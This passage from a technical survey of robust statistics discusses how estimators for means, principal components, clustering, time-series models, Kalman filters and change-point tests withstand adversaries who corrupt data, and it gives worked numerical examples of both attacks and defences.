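An adversary who sees the sample is at least as strong as one who does not, because the first can imitate the second. Vallinayagam and colleagues need a small allowance in ε for this comparison, since the number of corrupted points varies by chance. The size of the advantage depends on the task. Canonne and colleagues found that, for normal data, seeing the sample helps the adversary more when the task is testing the mean than when it is estimating the mean.

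Lechner and colleagues constructed a class of distributions that becomes impossible to learn once the adversary sees the sample. Their construction relies on the difference between adding points and removing them. Ben-David and colleagues had shown in 2023 that any class of distributions learnable from clean data remains learnable when an oblivious adversary adds points. Some learnable classes stop being learnable if the adversary can remove points instead.

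Lechner and colleagues showed that when an adversary sees the sample, adding points can have the same effect as removing them. Suppose that samples from two distributions would look alike if a few telltale points were deleted from each. An adversary who can only add points can also make them look alike, by giving each sample the other's telltale points. In the paper's example, one such adversary defeats every learning method without knowing the true distribution.

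Iverson and colleagues also consider a much weaker adversary, who can only replace points with fresh draws from the true distribution. In 100 dimensions, replacing 10% of 10,000 points typically moves the mean by about 0.04, and this shift vanishes as the sample grows. If the adversary instead chooses the replacements after seeing the data, a shift of order ε remains however large the sample is.

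An adversary who sees the whole sample can also undermine ordinary validation. An analyst who does not know ε can run the 2016 algorithms with a range of values and use held-out data to choose among the results. But the adversary can coordinate the false points in the held-out data with those in the rest, so the two parts are no longer independent. Diakonikolas and colleagues restore the guarantee by limiting the algorithm to a finite set of possible answers, fixed before it sees any data. With enough held-out points, the comparison is reliable for all these answers at once, including any the adversary tries to promote.

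## Small changes to every data point, 2018–2026

High-breakdown estimators need at least half of the data to be genuine. Lai and Bayraktar (2018), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Robust Estimators*, objected that an intruder with access to a database can change every entry, a case that breakdown points don't describe. No estimator can withstand changes of unlimited size to every entry, so Lai and Bayraktar limited the size of the changes instead of their number (the bounded-perturbation model) and asked which estimators' results change least.

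### The adversarial influence function

The attacker sees the n values and adds a change Δᵢ to each of them, subject to

(1/n) Σ|Δᵢ|^p ≤ ρ^p.

With p = 1 the limit applies to the average change, and with p = 2 to the root-mean-square change. As p goes to infinity, it becomes a limit on the largest single change. If S(ρ) is the largest shift in an estimate T that the attacker can cause, the adversarial influence function is

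AIF(T, x, p) = lim_{ρ→0} S(ρ)/ρ.

A value of 2 means a small budget moves the estimate by about twice the budget. This influence function measures the effect of moving all the data by a vanishingly small distance, whereas Hampel's measures the effect of moving a vanishingly small share of the data any distance.

The best attack depends on cᵢ, the rate at which the estimate responds to the i-th value. With p = 1, the attacker uses the whole budget to change the value with the largest |cᵢ| by nρ. With p = 2, the attacker changes every value in proportion to its cᵢ. With a limit on the largest change, the attacker moves every value by ρ in whichever direction helps.

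Huber's estimator clips distant values, so a small change to a clipped value has no effect, and the attacker changes only the unclipped ones. If these make up a share f of the data, the attacker can move all of them by ρf^(−1/p), which moves the estimate by the same amount. The adversarial influence is therefore f^(−1/p). For f = 0.8, this is 1.12 with p = 2 and 1.25 with p = 1. A trimmed mean that keeps 80% of the points has the same adversarial influence.

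No M-estimator of a centre can score below 1, because shifting every data point by the same amount shifts the estimate by that amount too. The mean scores exactly 1 for every p, because every point has equal influence on it and the attacker gains nothing by concentrating the budget. The table compares three estimators on a large normal sample with standard deviation 1.

| Estimator | AIF, p = 1 | AIF, p = 2 | Gross-error sensitivity |
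|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 | No limit |
| Huber's, with k = 1.14 | 1.34 | 1.16 | 1.53 |
| Median of an odd number n of values | n | √n | 1.25 |

The estimators rank in opposite orders on the two measures. The mean is the least sensitive to small changes to every data point, but a single outlier can move it arbitrarily far.

The median's scores grow with n because the definition considers only changes smaller than the gaps between neighbouring values. With a realistic budget, the median's shift is finite but still large. An attacker who may change values by 0.01 standard deviations on average can raise the 9% of values just above the median to a common level, which moves the median by 0.22 standard deviations, 22 times as far as the mean can move.

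### Changes that are not vanishingly small

Lai and Bayraktar acknowledge that their measure covers only vanishing changes. Chao and Dobriban (2023), in *Statistical Estimation Under Distribution Shift*, proved a result for changes of any size. If the attacker may change the values by ρ in root mean square, no estimator has a smaller worst-case squared error than the mean. For n values with standard deviation σ, that error is

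(ρ + σ/√n)².

With 100 values, a standard deviation of σ = 1 and shifts of at most ρ = 0.1 per value, the worst-case expected squared error of the sample mean is about 0.04, compared with 0.01 for clean data. The worst attacker knows the true centre and shifts every value in the direction in which the sample mean already differs from it by chance. An attacker who shifts every value by ρ in a direction chosen in advance causes an error of only 0.02. More data reduces the error due to chance, but ρ² always remains.

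The result holds for normal data and for data whose distribution the analyst doesn't know, but the answer can differ for other known distributions. For example, if the values are uniform over an interval of known width, then on clean data the midpoint between the smallest and largest values is far more accurate than the mean. Chao and Dobriban switch to the mean only when ρ exceeds roughly 1/n.

They also proved that least-squares regression has the smallest worst-case prediction error when the attacker changes only the targets. This doesn't carry over to an autoregression, where a changed value is also a predictor in later rows.

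### Compromise estimators

Lai and Bayraktar then looked for the estimator with the smallest adversarial influence at p = 2 among those whose gross-error sensitivity stays below a chosen limit. For symmetric data with density f₀, the slope of the optimal ψ is

ψ′(x) = ν − ϑ/f₀(x)

wherever this is positive, and zero elsewhere. The constants ν and ϑ depend on the limit. For normal data the slope is greatest at the centre and falls gradually to zero, whereas the slope of Huber's function drops abruptly at k. The improvement is small. With the limit at 1.53, the optimal estimator scores 1.135 and Huber's scores 1.158.

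In the worked example, the data follow an exponential distribution with standard deviation 1 and an unknown starting point. With a sensitivity limit of 3, the slope falls from 1.04 at the starting point to zero at 4.8 units above it. Capping the effect of gross outliers in this way gives an adversarial influence of about 1.008, less than 1% above the mean's.

Bayraktar and Lai (2019), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multivariate Robust Estimation*, extended the measure to several parameters and to data with several columns. They sum the absolute changes in the parameters, and for q parameters the attacker tries all 2^q combinations of increases and decreases and picks the most damaging. For joint estimates of a centre and a spread, the search for the best M-estimator splits into two single-parameter problems, and the same conflict with outlier resistance appears.

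An attacker can also combine a few gross outliers with small changes to every other point. Pittas and Pensia allow this and limit the average change to ρ in each direction separately. In 100 dimensions, a typical point can therefore move 10ρ in total. They show that polynomial-time algorithms can still estimate the mean to within a constant factor of the best possible error.

### Turning a principal subspace

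In an attack on PCA, the attacker tries to rotate the subspace the analyst finds. In 2017 Pimentel-Alarcón, Biswas and Solís-Lemus studied an attacker who adds one point to data that lie exactly in a low-dimensional subspace. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Subspace Learning* (2019), Li, Lai and Cui let the attacker see the whole table and change any of its entries, as long as the squared changes add up to at most η². They measured the damage by the largest angle between the old and new subspaces, which is at most 90 degrees.

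The answer depends on the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … of the centred data, each of which is the square root of the summed squares along one principal direction. If the data lie exactly in the k directions that the analyst keeps, and the change has rank one, the best attack turns the subspace by an angle θ with

sin θ = η/σₖ,

and by 90 degrees once η exceeds σₖ. A budget of half the smallest singular value is therefore enough for 30 degrees. Rank-one changes include altering one row, adding one row and deleting one column.

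Real data usually vary in more than k directions, so the attacker only needs to make direction k+1 stronger than direction k. A rank-one change achieves this when η reaches σₖ − σₖ₊₁. Without the rank restriction, (σₖ − σₖ₊₁)/√2 is enough, because the attacker can weaken one direction while strengthening the other. Below that threshold, the angle never exceeds 45 degrees.

In the earlier network example with two unrelated flows, the variances were 30 and 25 and the detector kept one direction. Over a week of 2,016 slots, the singular values are 245.9 and 224.5. To make them equal, an unrestricted attacker needs η of about 15.2, or 0.34 units per slot in root mean square, which damps the swings of the first flow by 4.4% and amplifies those of the second by 4.8%. The slightest further change then turns the normal direction by 90 degrees. An analyst can reduce this risk by choosing k where the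 gap between consecutive singular values is large.

### PCA when every cell may be wrong

Awasthi, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations*, looked for a defence against an adversary who may change every cell of the training data by up to δ. This can move a point along a unit direction v by at most δ times the sum of the absolute entries of v. With 10,000 columns, the sum is 100 for a direction spread evenly over all of them and 10 for a direction spread evenly over 100 of them. A subspace's robustness parameter κ is the largest such sum among its unit directions, and it lies between 1 and the square root of the number of columns.

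Their algorithm first searches for a table within δ of the observed one that a low-dimensional subspace fits well. It then finds a subspace with small κ that fits this table. If a good subspace with small κ exists for the true data, the one the algorithm finds also fits the true data well, up to constant factors and an additional error that depends on δκ. They prove that no method can avoid an error of order δ²κ² per point.

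For points of length 1 in 10,000 columns, ordinary PCA is safe only if δ is well below 0.01. With κ = 10, the new method is safe if δ is well below 0.1. At δ = 0.02, the total change to a point can be twice the point's length, but it moves the point by at most 0.2 within the subspace.

Awasthi and colleagues also used the method to choose starting centres for k-means, and updated the centres with a new robust mean. For well-separated clusters, this improves the tolerance in the same way, with κ measured on the subspace containing the cluster centres.

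The benefit depends on finding a subspace with small κ. In a set of small photographs with 1,024 values per colour channel, a 200-dimensional subspace captured more than 99% of the signal with κ between 19 and 21, compared with a maximum of 32. This would improve tolerance by a factor of about 1.6. The decomposition of Candès and colleagues needs the opposite kind of data, whose principal directions are spread over many columns.

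*Estimating Principal Components under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) showed that κ nearly determines the unavoidable error when the data are random draws from a fixed covariance model. When a single sparse direction stands out from uniform noise, an earlier guarantee allowed only perturbations that shrink with the sixth power of the desired error, a factor of one in a million for an error of 0.1. *Sparse Principal Component Analysis with Non-Oblivious Adversarial Perturbations* (2024) proved that the direction can be recovered under larger perturbations.

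### Learning a whole distribution

*Robust Learnability of Sample-Compressible Distributions under Noisy or Adversarial Perturbations* (Boushehrian and Najafi, 2025) considered distributions that a few well-chosen sample points can describe. For example, two points, one standard deviation below and above the mean, describe a one-dimensional normal distribution. The learner tries many small groups of observed points, with many guesses at how far each point has moved, and uses the remaining data to choose among the resulting distributions.

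In Boushehrian and Najafi's model, random noise may affect every point, but the adversary may change only s of the n points, each coordinate by at most C. The required sample grows only with the logarithm of C, so large changes require only slightly more data than small ones. It also grows with ds²/ε₀², where d is the number of columns and ε₀ the permitted error. With a million points, ten columns and ε₀ = 0.1, the method can handle about 32 corrupted points, ignoring constants and logarithms. The filter from 2016 can handle a fixed share of corrupted points, but it applies to narrower classes of distributions. Their result is purely theoretical, and the search could take exponential time.

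### Distributionally robust k-means

Ordinary k-means has some protection against small changes. If the attacker changes the points by ρ in root mean square, the root-mean-square distance to any fixed set of centres changes by at most ρ. The best centres for the corrupted data are therefore at most 2ρ worse on the clean data than the best centres for the clean data.

The grouping is less stable. In the earlier example with 51 points at 0, 50 at 10 and 50 at 20, k-means with k = 2 puts the middle group with the points at 20. If the middle group moves 0.025 toward 0, k-means puts it with the points at 0 instead.

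Malik, Kargin and Hassibi (2026), in *Distributionally Robust K-Means Clustering*, choose centres that minimise the worst average squared distance over all distributions within a Wasserstein distance r of the data. In their algorithm, a penalty γ > 1 stands in for r, and a smaller γ represents a stronger adversary. Each point x receives weights πⱼ over the centres μⱼ that minimise

Σⱼ πⱼ‖x − μⱼ‖² + ‖x − Σⱼ πⱼμⱼ‖²/(γ − 1).

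The algorithm assigns all the weight of a point well inside a cluster to one centre, but it may split the weight of a point near a boundary between centres. It then updates the centres and repeats. No step increases the objective, and the algorithm converges quickly near a suitable local optimum. If the true distribution lies within r of the data, the true cost is at most the worst-case cost.

Malik and colleagues added random noise to 2.5% or 5% of the points in small samples and counted how many of the corrupted points were among those farthest from their centres. The table gives the average share found.

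| Data | k | k-means++ | Trimmed k-means++ | Distributionally robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, 500 points, 2.5% corrupted | 10 | 0.46 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| MNIST digits, 1,000 points, 5% corrupted | 10 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| MNIST digits, 1,000 points, 5% corrupted | 20 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| NIPS, 800 points, 5% corrupted | 10 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| NIPS, 800 points, 5% corrupted | 20 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

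On 2,000 images of clothing, 40% of them with added noise, the new method classified 84% correctly on average, compared with 63% for k-means++. In their worst runs, the new method classified 81% correctly and k-means++ classified 33%.

These tests used random noise of limited size, but the formula shows that the method is weak against distant outliers. With k = 1, it returns the ordinary mean for any γ. With k = 2, a sufficiently distant outlier still makes it merge two groups of 50, as in ordinary k-means. Malik and colleagues' own bound also requires r to grow with the outliers' distance. To cover a share c of outliers at a Wasserstein distance D from the clean distribution, r must be at least √c·D plus an allowance for sampling error. If 5% of the data are outliers at a distance of 100, r must exceed 22.

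### Whether small changes are the cheaper attack

Defenders of the classical measures can reply that forging a few entries is often easier than rewriting a whole database. In the network example, an attacker can turn the normal direction by adding about 96 units to the second flow in a single slot, while amplifying the flow slightly in every slot requires changes totaling about 960 units. But if the limit applies to the sum of squares, the small changes require an η of only 21, compared with 96 for the single large change. The attacker's choice therefore depends on whether the main obstacle is access, total volume or an alarm that reacts to large values.

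The evidence for small changes is mixed. Lai and Bayraktar justify their limit on the size of changes with the example of altered images, where people would notice a large distortion. Chao and Dobriban give the example of hospitals whose imaging techniques differ slightly, which shifts every image without any attacker. The fitting attack by Alfeld and colleagues is more direct evidence that tiny changes can do harm, but it comes only from short simulated series.

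Rounding makes small changes harder but doesn't prevent their effect. If the warehouse stores temperatures in whole degrees, an intruder can't add 0.1 to every reading, but adding 1 to a tenth of them raises the mean just as much. The root-mean-square change is then 0.32 instead of 0.1, so rounding hinders an attacker mainly when the limit on changes gives more weight to large individual ones. An intruder who warms the sensor by 0.1 degrees avoids even this difficulty, because about a tenth of the readings then round up to the next degree.

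Checking that each reading falls within a plausible range catches large changes but misses small ones. The operators could catch a uniform shift only by comparing the average reading with that of a thermometer the intruder can't tamper with.

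## Vector autoregressions, linear dynamical systems and change points, 2016–2026

By 2015, fast algorithms could fit a regression with error about the size of the noise even when an adversary had falsified some of the data, provided the rows were independent. No comparable algorithm existed for time series. In *Efficient and Consistent Robust Time Series Analysis*, Bhatia, Jain and colleagues (2016) pointed out that most robust estimators for autoregressions either took exponential time or had no error bound for a series of finite length. They gave the first fast algorithm that provably recovers the coefficients despite false readings.

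### Why guarantees for independent rows do not carry over

A vector autoregression describes several series at once:

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + eₜ₊₁.

Here xₜ is a list of d values, such as the readings of five sensors in the same hour, and eₜ₊₁ is the random shock. The entry in row i and column j of the matrix A is the weight of sensor j's current reading in the prediction of sensor i's next one. Control engineers call the same equation a linear dynamical system and call xₜ its state. An ordinary AR(p) model fits this form if xₜ holds the last p values of the series.

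Suppose an intruder adds θₜ to the reading at time t. The observed values x̃ₜ = xₜ + θₜ then satisfy

x̃ₜ₊₁ = A x̃ₜ + eₜ₊₁ + (θₜ₊₁ − Aθₜ).

A single false state spoils two transitions, because it is the outcome of the first and the predictor in the second. This is the vector form of Yang and Sandberg's residual patch. A shock to the system itself, called an innovation outlier, spoils only one transition.

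Dependence also undermines the proofs. The filter for high-dimensional data treats an unusual number of points far out in one direction as a sign of corruption, but in a persistent series, one large genuine shock can put many consecutive states there. In *RobustLDS*, Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi (2026) give this as the reason they could not simply adopt the iterative filters developed for regression on independent data.

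### Correcting groups of rows in a single series

Bhatia and colleagues estimate the corruption and subtract it, so they never have to delete any rows. They divide the rows of an AR(p) regression into groups of p, so the p+1 rows that a false value spoils fall within two neighbouring groups. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Clip every reading at a limit slightly above the largest value that a clean series of this length should reach.
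2. Start by assuming that there is no corruption, and fit the model by least squares.
3. Add the residuals to the current estimate of the corruption, keep the groups with the largest sums of squares, and set the rest to zero.
4. Subtract the estimated corruption from the targets, refit, and repeat from step 3 until the estimate stops changing.

For a series of T values, the error in the coefficients shrinks roughly as √(p log T / T), as long as the number of false values stays below a constant times

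(m/M) · T/(p log T).

M and m are the largest and smallest values of the series' spectral density, which measures how much of its variance lies at each frequency. The exact condition is somewhat stricter. For an AR(1) series with coefficient 0.8, M/m is 81. If the series has 10,000 values, the formula allows about 13 false values, ignoring its unspecified constant. It would allow about 1,090 if the series had no persistence. The permitted share falls slowly as the series grows, whereas the p+1 rule for high-breakdown regression gives a fixed share.

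The proof requires the adversary to choose the times without seeing the random shocks. In simulations where the false values were 10 to 20 units too high and occurred at random times, Bhatia and colleagues' method recovered the coefficients more accurately than least squares and two methods that treat each row separately. Such large errors, all in the same direction, are easier to find than the ones an adversary would choose.

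### Shocks that hit a majority of the steps

An adversary who disturbs the system itself leaves the record accurate, which makes a much stronger result possible. Kim and Lavaei (2024), in *Prevailing against Adversarial Noncentral Disturbances*, studied a system with no ordinary noise. At each step, an attack occurs with probability p, and otherwise the next state is exactly Axₜ. They estimate A by minimising the sum of absolute errors,

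Σ ‖xₜ₊₁ − A xₜ‖₁.

For a single series, the solution is a weighted median of the ratios xₜ₊₁/xₜ, with weights |xₜ|. The ratio equals the true coefficient at every step without an attack. If attacks occur at fewer than half of the steps, the other steps have most of the total weight in a long series, so the median equals the true coefficient however large the attacks are.

The estimator can still recover the true coefficient when most steps are attacked, if each shock is equally likely to be positive or negative. If attacks occur at 90% of the steps, then on average 45% of the weight lies above the true coefficient, 45% below it and 10% exactly on it, so the median is still right. The adversary may choose the size of each shock freely, even making all the positive shocks much larger than the negative ones. More attacks require a longer series. In a central step of the proof, the required length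 is proportional to 1/[p(1−p)²], which is about 14 times as large at an attack rate of p = 0.9 as at p = 0.5.

If the signs of the attacks are not balanced, an adversary who attacks 60% of the steps can put 60% of the weight on one side and move the median. Kim and Lavaei give an extreme example in which the adversary always adds a shock of one unit with the opposite sign to the current state. With a true coefficient of 0.8 and a starting value of 0.5, the series begins 0.5, −0.6, 0.52, −0.58. Any method that predicts each value from the previous one will find a negative coefficient.

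For several series, the theorem also requires that the shocks move the state in every direction and that A shrink every state. The shocks help the analyst because without them the state would decay to zero and provide little information about A.

Exact recovery is impossible when ordinary noise enters at every step, as it does in most real series. According to Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi, two further papers by Kim and Lavaei in 2026 allow such noise. One fits each row of A by least absolute deviations, uses that fit to screen the data, and refits by least squares. The other uses Huber's estimator. For linear systems with symmetric noise, both methods have an error that shrinks as 1/√T.

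### Many runs of the same system

If an engineer can restart a system and record it many times, the runs are independent of one another, even though the values within each run are not. In *Outlier-Robust Linear System Identification Under Heavy-tailed Noise*, Kanakeri and Mitra (2025) used this independence to tolerate strong contamination of a fraction η of the N runs.

The method resembles median-of-means. It divides the runs into K buckets, fits A by least squares in each bucket, and returns the spatial median of the K matrices. Each fit uses only the last transition of each run, so its rows are independent. With 1,000 runs of 100 transitions each, the method uses only 1,000 of the 100,000 transitions.

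With high probability, the error is at most of order

d^{3/2} (√(1/N) + √η) / √λ,

where λ measures how strongly the noise excites the system in its weakest direction. The first term vanishes as the number of runs grows and the second does not. Corrupting 1% of the runs adds 0.1 inside the brackets, and corrupting 4% adds 0.2.

The buckets also limit η. As with median-of-means, there must be more than twice as many buckets as false runs, so each bucket holds fewer than 1/(2η) runs. In the proof, the number of runs needed for a reliable least-squares fit grows as d², so the largest tolerable η falls as 1/d². It is 25 times smaller for ten series than for two.

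The theorem doesn't require the system to be stable, and it assumes only a finite fourth moment for the noise. However, Kanakeri and Mitra leave open the case of a single run, which is all a utility has when it forecasts electricity demand from its own history.

### Trimming times instead of transitions

*RobustLDS* addresses that case for a system with several series, when an adversary has corrupted s of the T observed states. Its starting point is least trimmed squares, with a change that accounts for the two transitions that each false state spoils. A variable zₜ is 1 if the analyst keeps time t and 0 otherwise. The method then looks for the A and z that minimise

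Σ zₜ zₜ₊₁ ‖x̃ₜ₊₁ − A x̃ₜ‖²,

while keeping exactly T − s times. The product zₜzₜ₊₁ is 1 only if both ends of a transition are kept. In the earlier series 0, 10, 0, 0, setting z to 0 at the second hour therefore removes both bad residuals.

Trying every choice of z is impractical, since there are about 75 million ways to drop five times out of 100. Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi instead alternate between two steps. Given A, they solve an easier problem in which z can take fractional values, then keep the T − s times with the largest values. Given z, they refit A by least squares. They propose four versions of the easier problem:

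- The sphere relaxation allows any real values of z whose sum and sum of squares both equal T − s.
- The semidefinite relaxation replaces the table of products zₜzᵤ with a matrix that has no negative eigenvalues and has z on its diagonal.
- The biconvex relaxation replaces each product with a new variable bₜ, which must lie between zₜ + zₜ₊₁ − 1 and the smaller of zₜ and zₜ₊₁. If z is 0 or 1, these limits force bₜ to equal the product.
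- The convexified relaxation adds a constant multiple of Σzₜ² to the objective. This makes the problem convex, and it doesn't change the ranking of solutions in which every z is 0 or 1.

For a fixed A, dynamic programming could find the best z exactly in a number of steps proportional to Ts, because each zₜ interacts only with its neighbours. The relaxations are therefore not strictly necessary in that case. Finding A and z together is harder. The alternating method starts from a least-squares fit to the corrupted data and may end at a poor solution, and Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi prove no error bound for it.

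### The group-sparse estimator and its error rate

They do prove a bound for a different estimator, which treats the corruption of each transition, uₜ = θₜ₊₁ − Aθₜ, as an unknown to be estimated. At most 2s of these vectors are nonzero. The estimator first drops every transition in which any reading at either end exceeds a limit r. It then minimises

½ Σ ‖x̃ₜ₊₁ − A x̃ₜ − uₜ‖² + λ Σ ‖uₜ‖

over A and all the uₜ. The penalty λ makes most of the uₜ exactly zero.

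For a fixed A, the best uₜ is zero if the residual is shorter than λ, and otherwise equals the part of the residual beyond λ. The method is therefore Huber regression applied to the length of each residual, plus a plausibility check on the readings that guards against extreme predictors. A second version drops the penalty and allows at most 2s nonzero vectors, which is least trimmed squares on the transitions.

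The theorem covers the penalised version when A has only k nonzero entries. Leaving out logarithms and factors that depend on the system's stability, the error is at most of order

√(k/T) + √(ds/T).

If a fixed share ε of the states is corrupt, the second term is √(dε), which more data cannot reduce. Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi consider the rate nearly optimal for estimating A and the corruption together. For A alone, results on independent data suggest that an error proportional to ε, rather than √ε, should be possible.

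The adversary must choose the corrupted times without seeing the data, but may then choose the false values with full knowledge of it. The system must also be strictly stable, and the length of series that the theorem requires grows with the fourth power of

J = Σ ‖Aⁱ‖,

the total size of all powers of A. For a single series with coefficient 0.8, J is 5 and J⁴ is 625. With coefficient 0.95, J is 20 and J⁴ is 160,000.

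The required length T also grows with k²s, where k is the number of nonzero entries and s the number of corrupted states, so the corrupted share s/T must stay below about 1/k². With the 150 nonzero entries used in the experiments, fewer than one state in 22,500 could be corrupted. The theorem therefore does not cover the experiments, which had at most 800 time points and up to 10% corruption. Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi attribute the square in k² to their method of proof.

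### What the experiments found

The experiments used 50 related series and 20 different matrices A, with 20 simulations for each matrix. All methods used the true total size of the entries of A, and the trimmed methods also used the true number of corrupted times. The table summarises the results under four kinds of corruption.

| Corruption | Most accurate methods | Penalised estimator |
|---|---|---|
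| Very heavy-tailed errors at random times | Semidefinite at low shares, biconvex at 10% | Better than least squares |
| The same errors in bursts of five | Semidefinite at low shares, convexified at 10% | Better than least squares |
| Reversed signs at random times | Semidefinite, biconvex and hard limit of 2s | Same as least squares |
| Moderate noise added to the largest states | Semidefinite, biconvex and hard limit of 2s | About the same as least squares |

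The penalised estimator, the only one with a theorem, gave little or no protection in the last two tests because the theorem sets λ high enough to exceed ordinary noise. With 50 series, 800 time points and a 5% chance of failure, λ is about 32, while a typical noise vector has a length of about 7. If an adversary keeps the length of every residual vector below 32, the estimator is the same as ordinary least squares.

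The last test corrupts the largest states, so the corruption depends on the data, which violates the theorem's assumption about the adversary. The best trimmed methods still did well. But none of the four tests used false values designed to mislead a particular estimator, as Alfeld and colleagues did for least squares.

### Tracking a hidden state

The Kalman filter estimates a system's current state from noisy measurements when the analyst already knows how the system behaves. At each step, it predicts the next state, then corrects that prediction by a fraction of the difference between the actual and predicted measurements.

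*Kalman Filtering with Adversarial Corruptions* (Chen, Koehler and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a random walk whose steps and measurement errors both have variance 1. In the long run, the Kalman filter moves its estimate 0.62 of the way from its prediction to each new measurement, so a measurement that is 1,000 too high raises the estimate by 620. This filter is simple exponential smoothing with λ = 0.62.

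Deleting measurements outside a fixed range doesn't help much, because after 10,000 steps the walk itself is typically about 100 units from its starting point. Any range wide enough to keep the genuine measurements also admits false ones that are wrong by 100 units.

In their model, each measurement falls under the adversary's control independently with probability η, and the adversary can coordinate all the false values. They compare their method with a Kalman filter that knows which measurements are false and ignores them. For any η below one half, the average excess loss is at most of order

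η log(1/η) · [m + d(σ²/τ²) log log T],

where m is the number of measurements per step, d is the dimension of the state, and σ² and τ² are the variances of the system's noise and the measurement noise. The factor log log T hardly grows: it is 2.2 for 10,000 steps and 2.6 for a million.

The method searches for a path of states and a set of trusted measurements that are consistent with the known system. It requires enough trusted measurements in every stretch of time to determine most of the state, and it combines information across stretches to recover the rest. A semidefinite relaxation lets the search run in polynomial time. For live use, a first pass produces a band around the likely path, and an ordinary Kalman filter then processes only the measurements consistent with that band.

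A much simpler filter is possible when the system is strictly stable. It uses only the most recent measurements and returns zero whenever its estimate is implausibly large. Its expected squared deviation from the uncorrupted filter is of order (η log(1/η))^{1/3}. Reducing η from 1% to 0.1% only about halves this bound.

The random timing of the corruption is essential. Suppose an adversary can instead choose which 5% of 10,000 measurements of the random walk to falsify. For the last 1,000 steps, the adversary invents a second random walk that starts from the true position, and replaces half of the measurements with measurements of the invented walk. Each walk then fits half of these measurements, and nothing in the data shows which is genuine. By the end the walks are typically about 45 units apart, so any estimate of the final position is off by at least 22 for one of them. The gap grows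 with the length of the series, whereas when estimating a mean, seeing the data typically gives the adversary only a limited advantage.

An adversary who chooses when to corrupt measurements can also hide part of a system. If a meter reports the states of ten rooms in a fixed rotation, an adversary who falsifies every tenth measurement can conceal one room completely. If 10% of the measurements were instead corrupted at random, each room's next measurement would have a 90% chance of being genuine.

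### Hiding and faking a shift in the mean

A change-point test detects when a series shifts to a new level. Robust versions existed before 2021, but their theory covered isolated outliers or errors with the same distribution at all times. *Adversarially Robust Change Point Detection* (Li and Yu, 2021) uses Huber's model, in which each observation comes from a contaminating distribution with probability at most ε, but lets the adversary choose a different contaminating distribution at every time point.

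Suppose the warehouse warms from 20 to 22 degrees and an intruder controls 10% of the readings. The intruder writes 30 before the change and 12 after it. The average is then 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 30 = 21 before the change and 0.9 × 22 + 0.1 × 12 = 21 after it, so a test that compares averages does not detect the change. In general, an intruder who controls a fraction ε of the readings can hide a shift of size κ by placing the false values κ/(2ε) above the old level before the change and κ/(2ε) below the new level after it. Comparing medians would reveal this particular attack. If the genuine readings are normal with a standard deviation of 1 degree, the medians still differ by about 1.7 degrees.

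An adversary can fake a shift just as easily. In a series with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, replacing 10% of the values with −3 in the first half and with 3 in the second makes the average jump from −0.3 to 0.3 at the midpoint.

Li and Yu calculated how large a genuine shift must be for any test to find it reliably. With n observations, standard deviation σ and at least L observations between changes, the shift must exceed a constant times

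σ √max{ε, log(n)/L}.

With n = 5,000 and L = 1,000, log(n)/L is 0.0085. Contamination well below 1% therefore has little effect on the smallest detectable shift, which grows with √ε above that level. At ε = 10%, by the lower bound, an adversary can completely hide some shifts of up to 0.63 standard deviations, however long the series is. In this worst case, the genuine data can have any distribution with the given variance. If the data are normal, the adversary can hide a shift of 0.28 standard deviations, as the earlier example of two contaminated normal curves implies.

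At each point in the series, the ARC test compares a robust mean of the previous 2h values with a robust mean of the next 2h values. To compute each mean, it uses some of the values to find the shortest interval that contains most of them, then averages the other values that fall inside that interval. It reports a change wherever the difference between the means exceeds a threshold and is the largest within 4h points on either side. If h is less than L/8 and the shift is large enough, then with high probability the test finds the correct number of changes and locates each to within 2h points.

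Li and Yu tried ARC and two other robust methods on daily air-pollution readings from Beijing, and each method found two changes. They then overwrote 100 of the first 1,000 values with one number and 50 of the remaining values with a smaller one. The two competing methods missed both original changes and reported a false one near the point where the inserted value changed. A version of ARC that estimates ε from the data still found the original two. In simulations, ARC made fewer errors than its competitors under strong attacks, but when the others found the right number of changes, they usually located them more precisely.

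The guarantee assumes independent observations. In an AR(1) series with coefficient 0.8, the average over a long window has nine times the variance it would have if the values were independent, so the test would need windows about nine times as long to be equally reliable. Strong contamination would also prevent the test from locating a change precisely. With 5,000 observations and ε = 10%, an adversary who chooses the times can place all 500 false values next to the change and move its apparent position by 500 observations.
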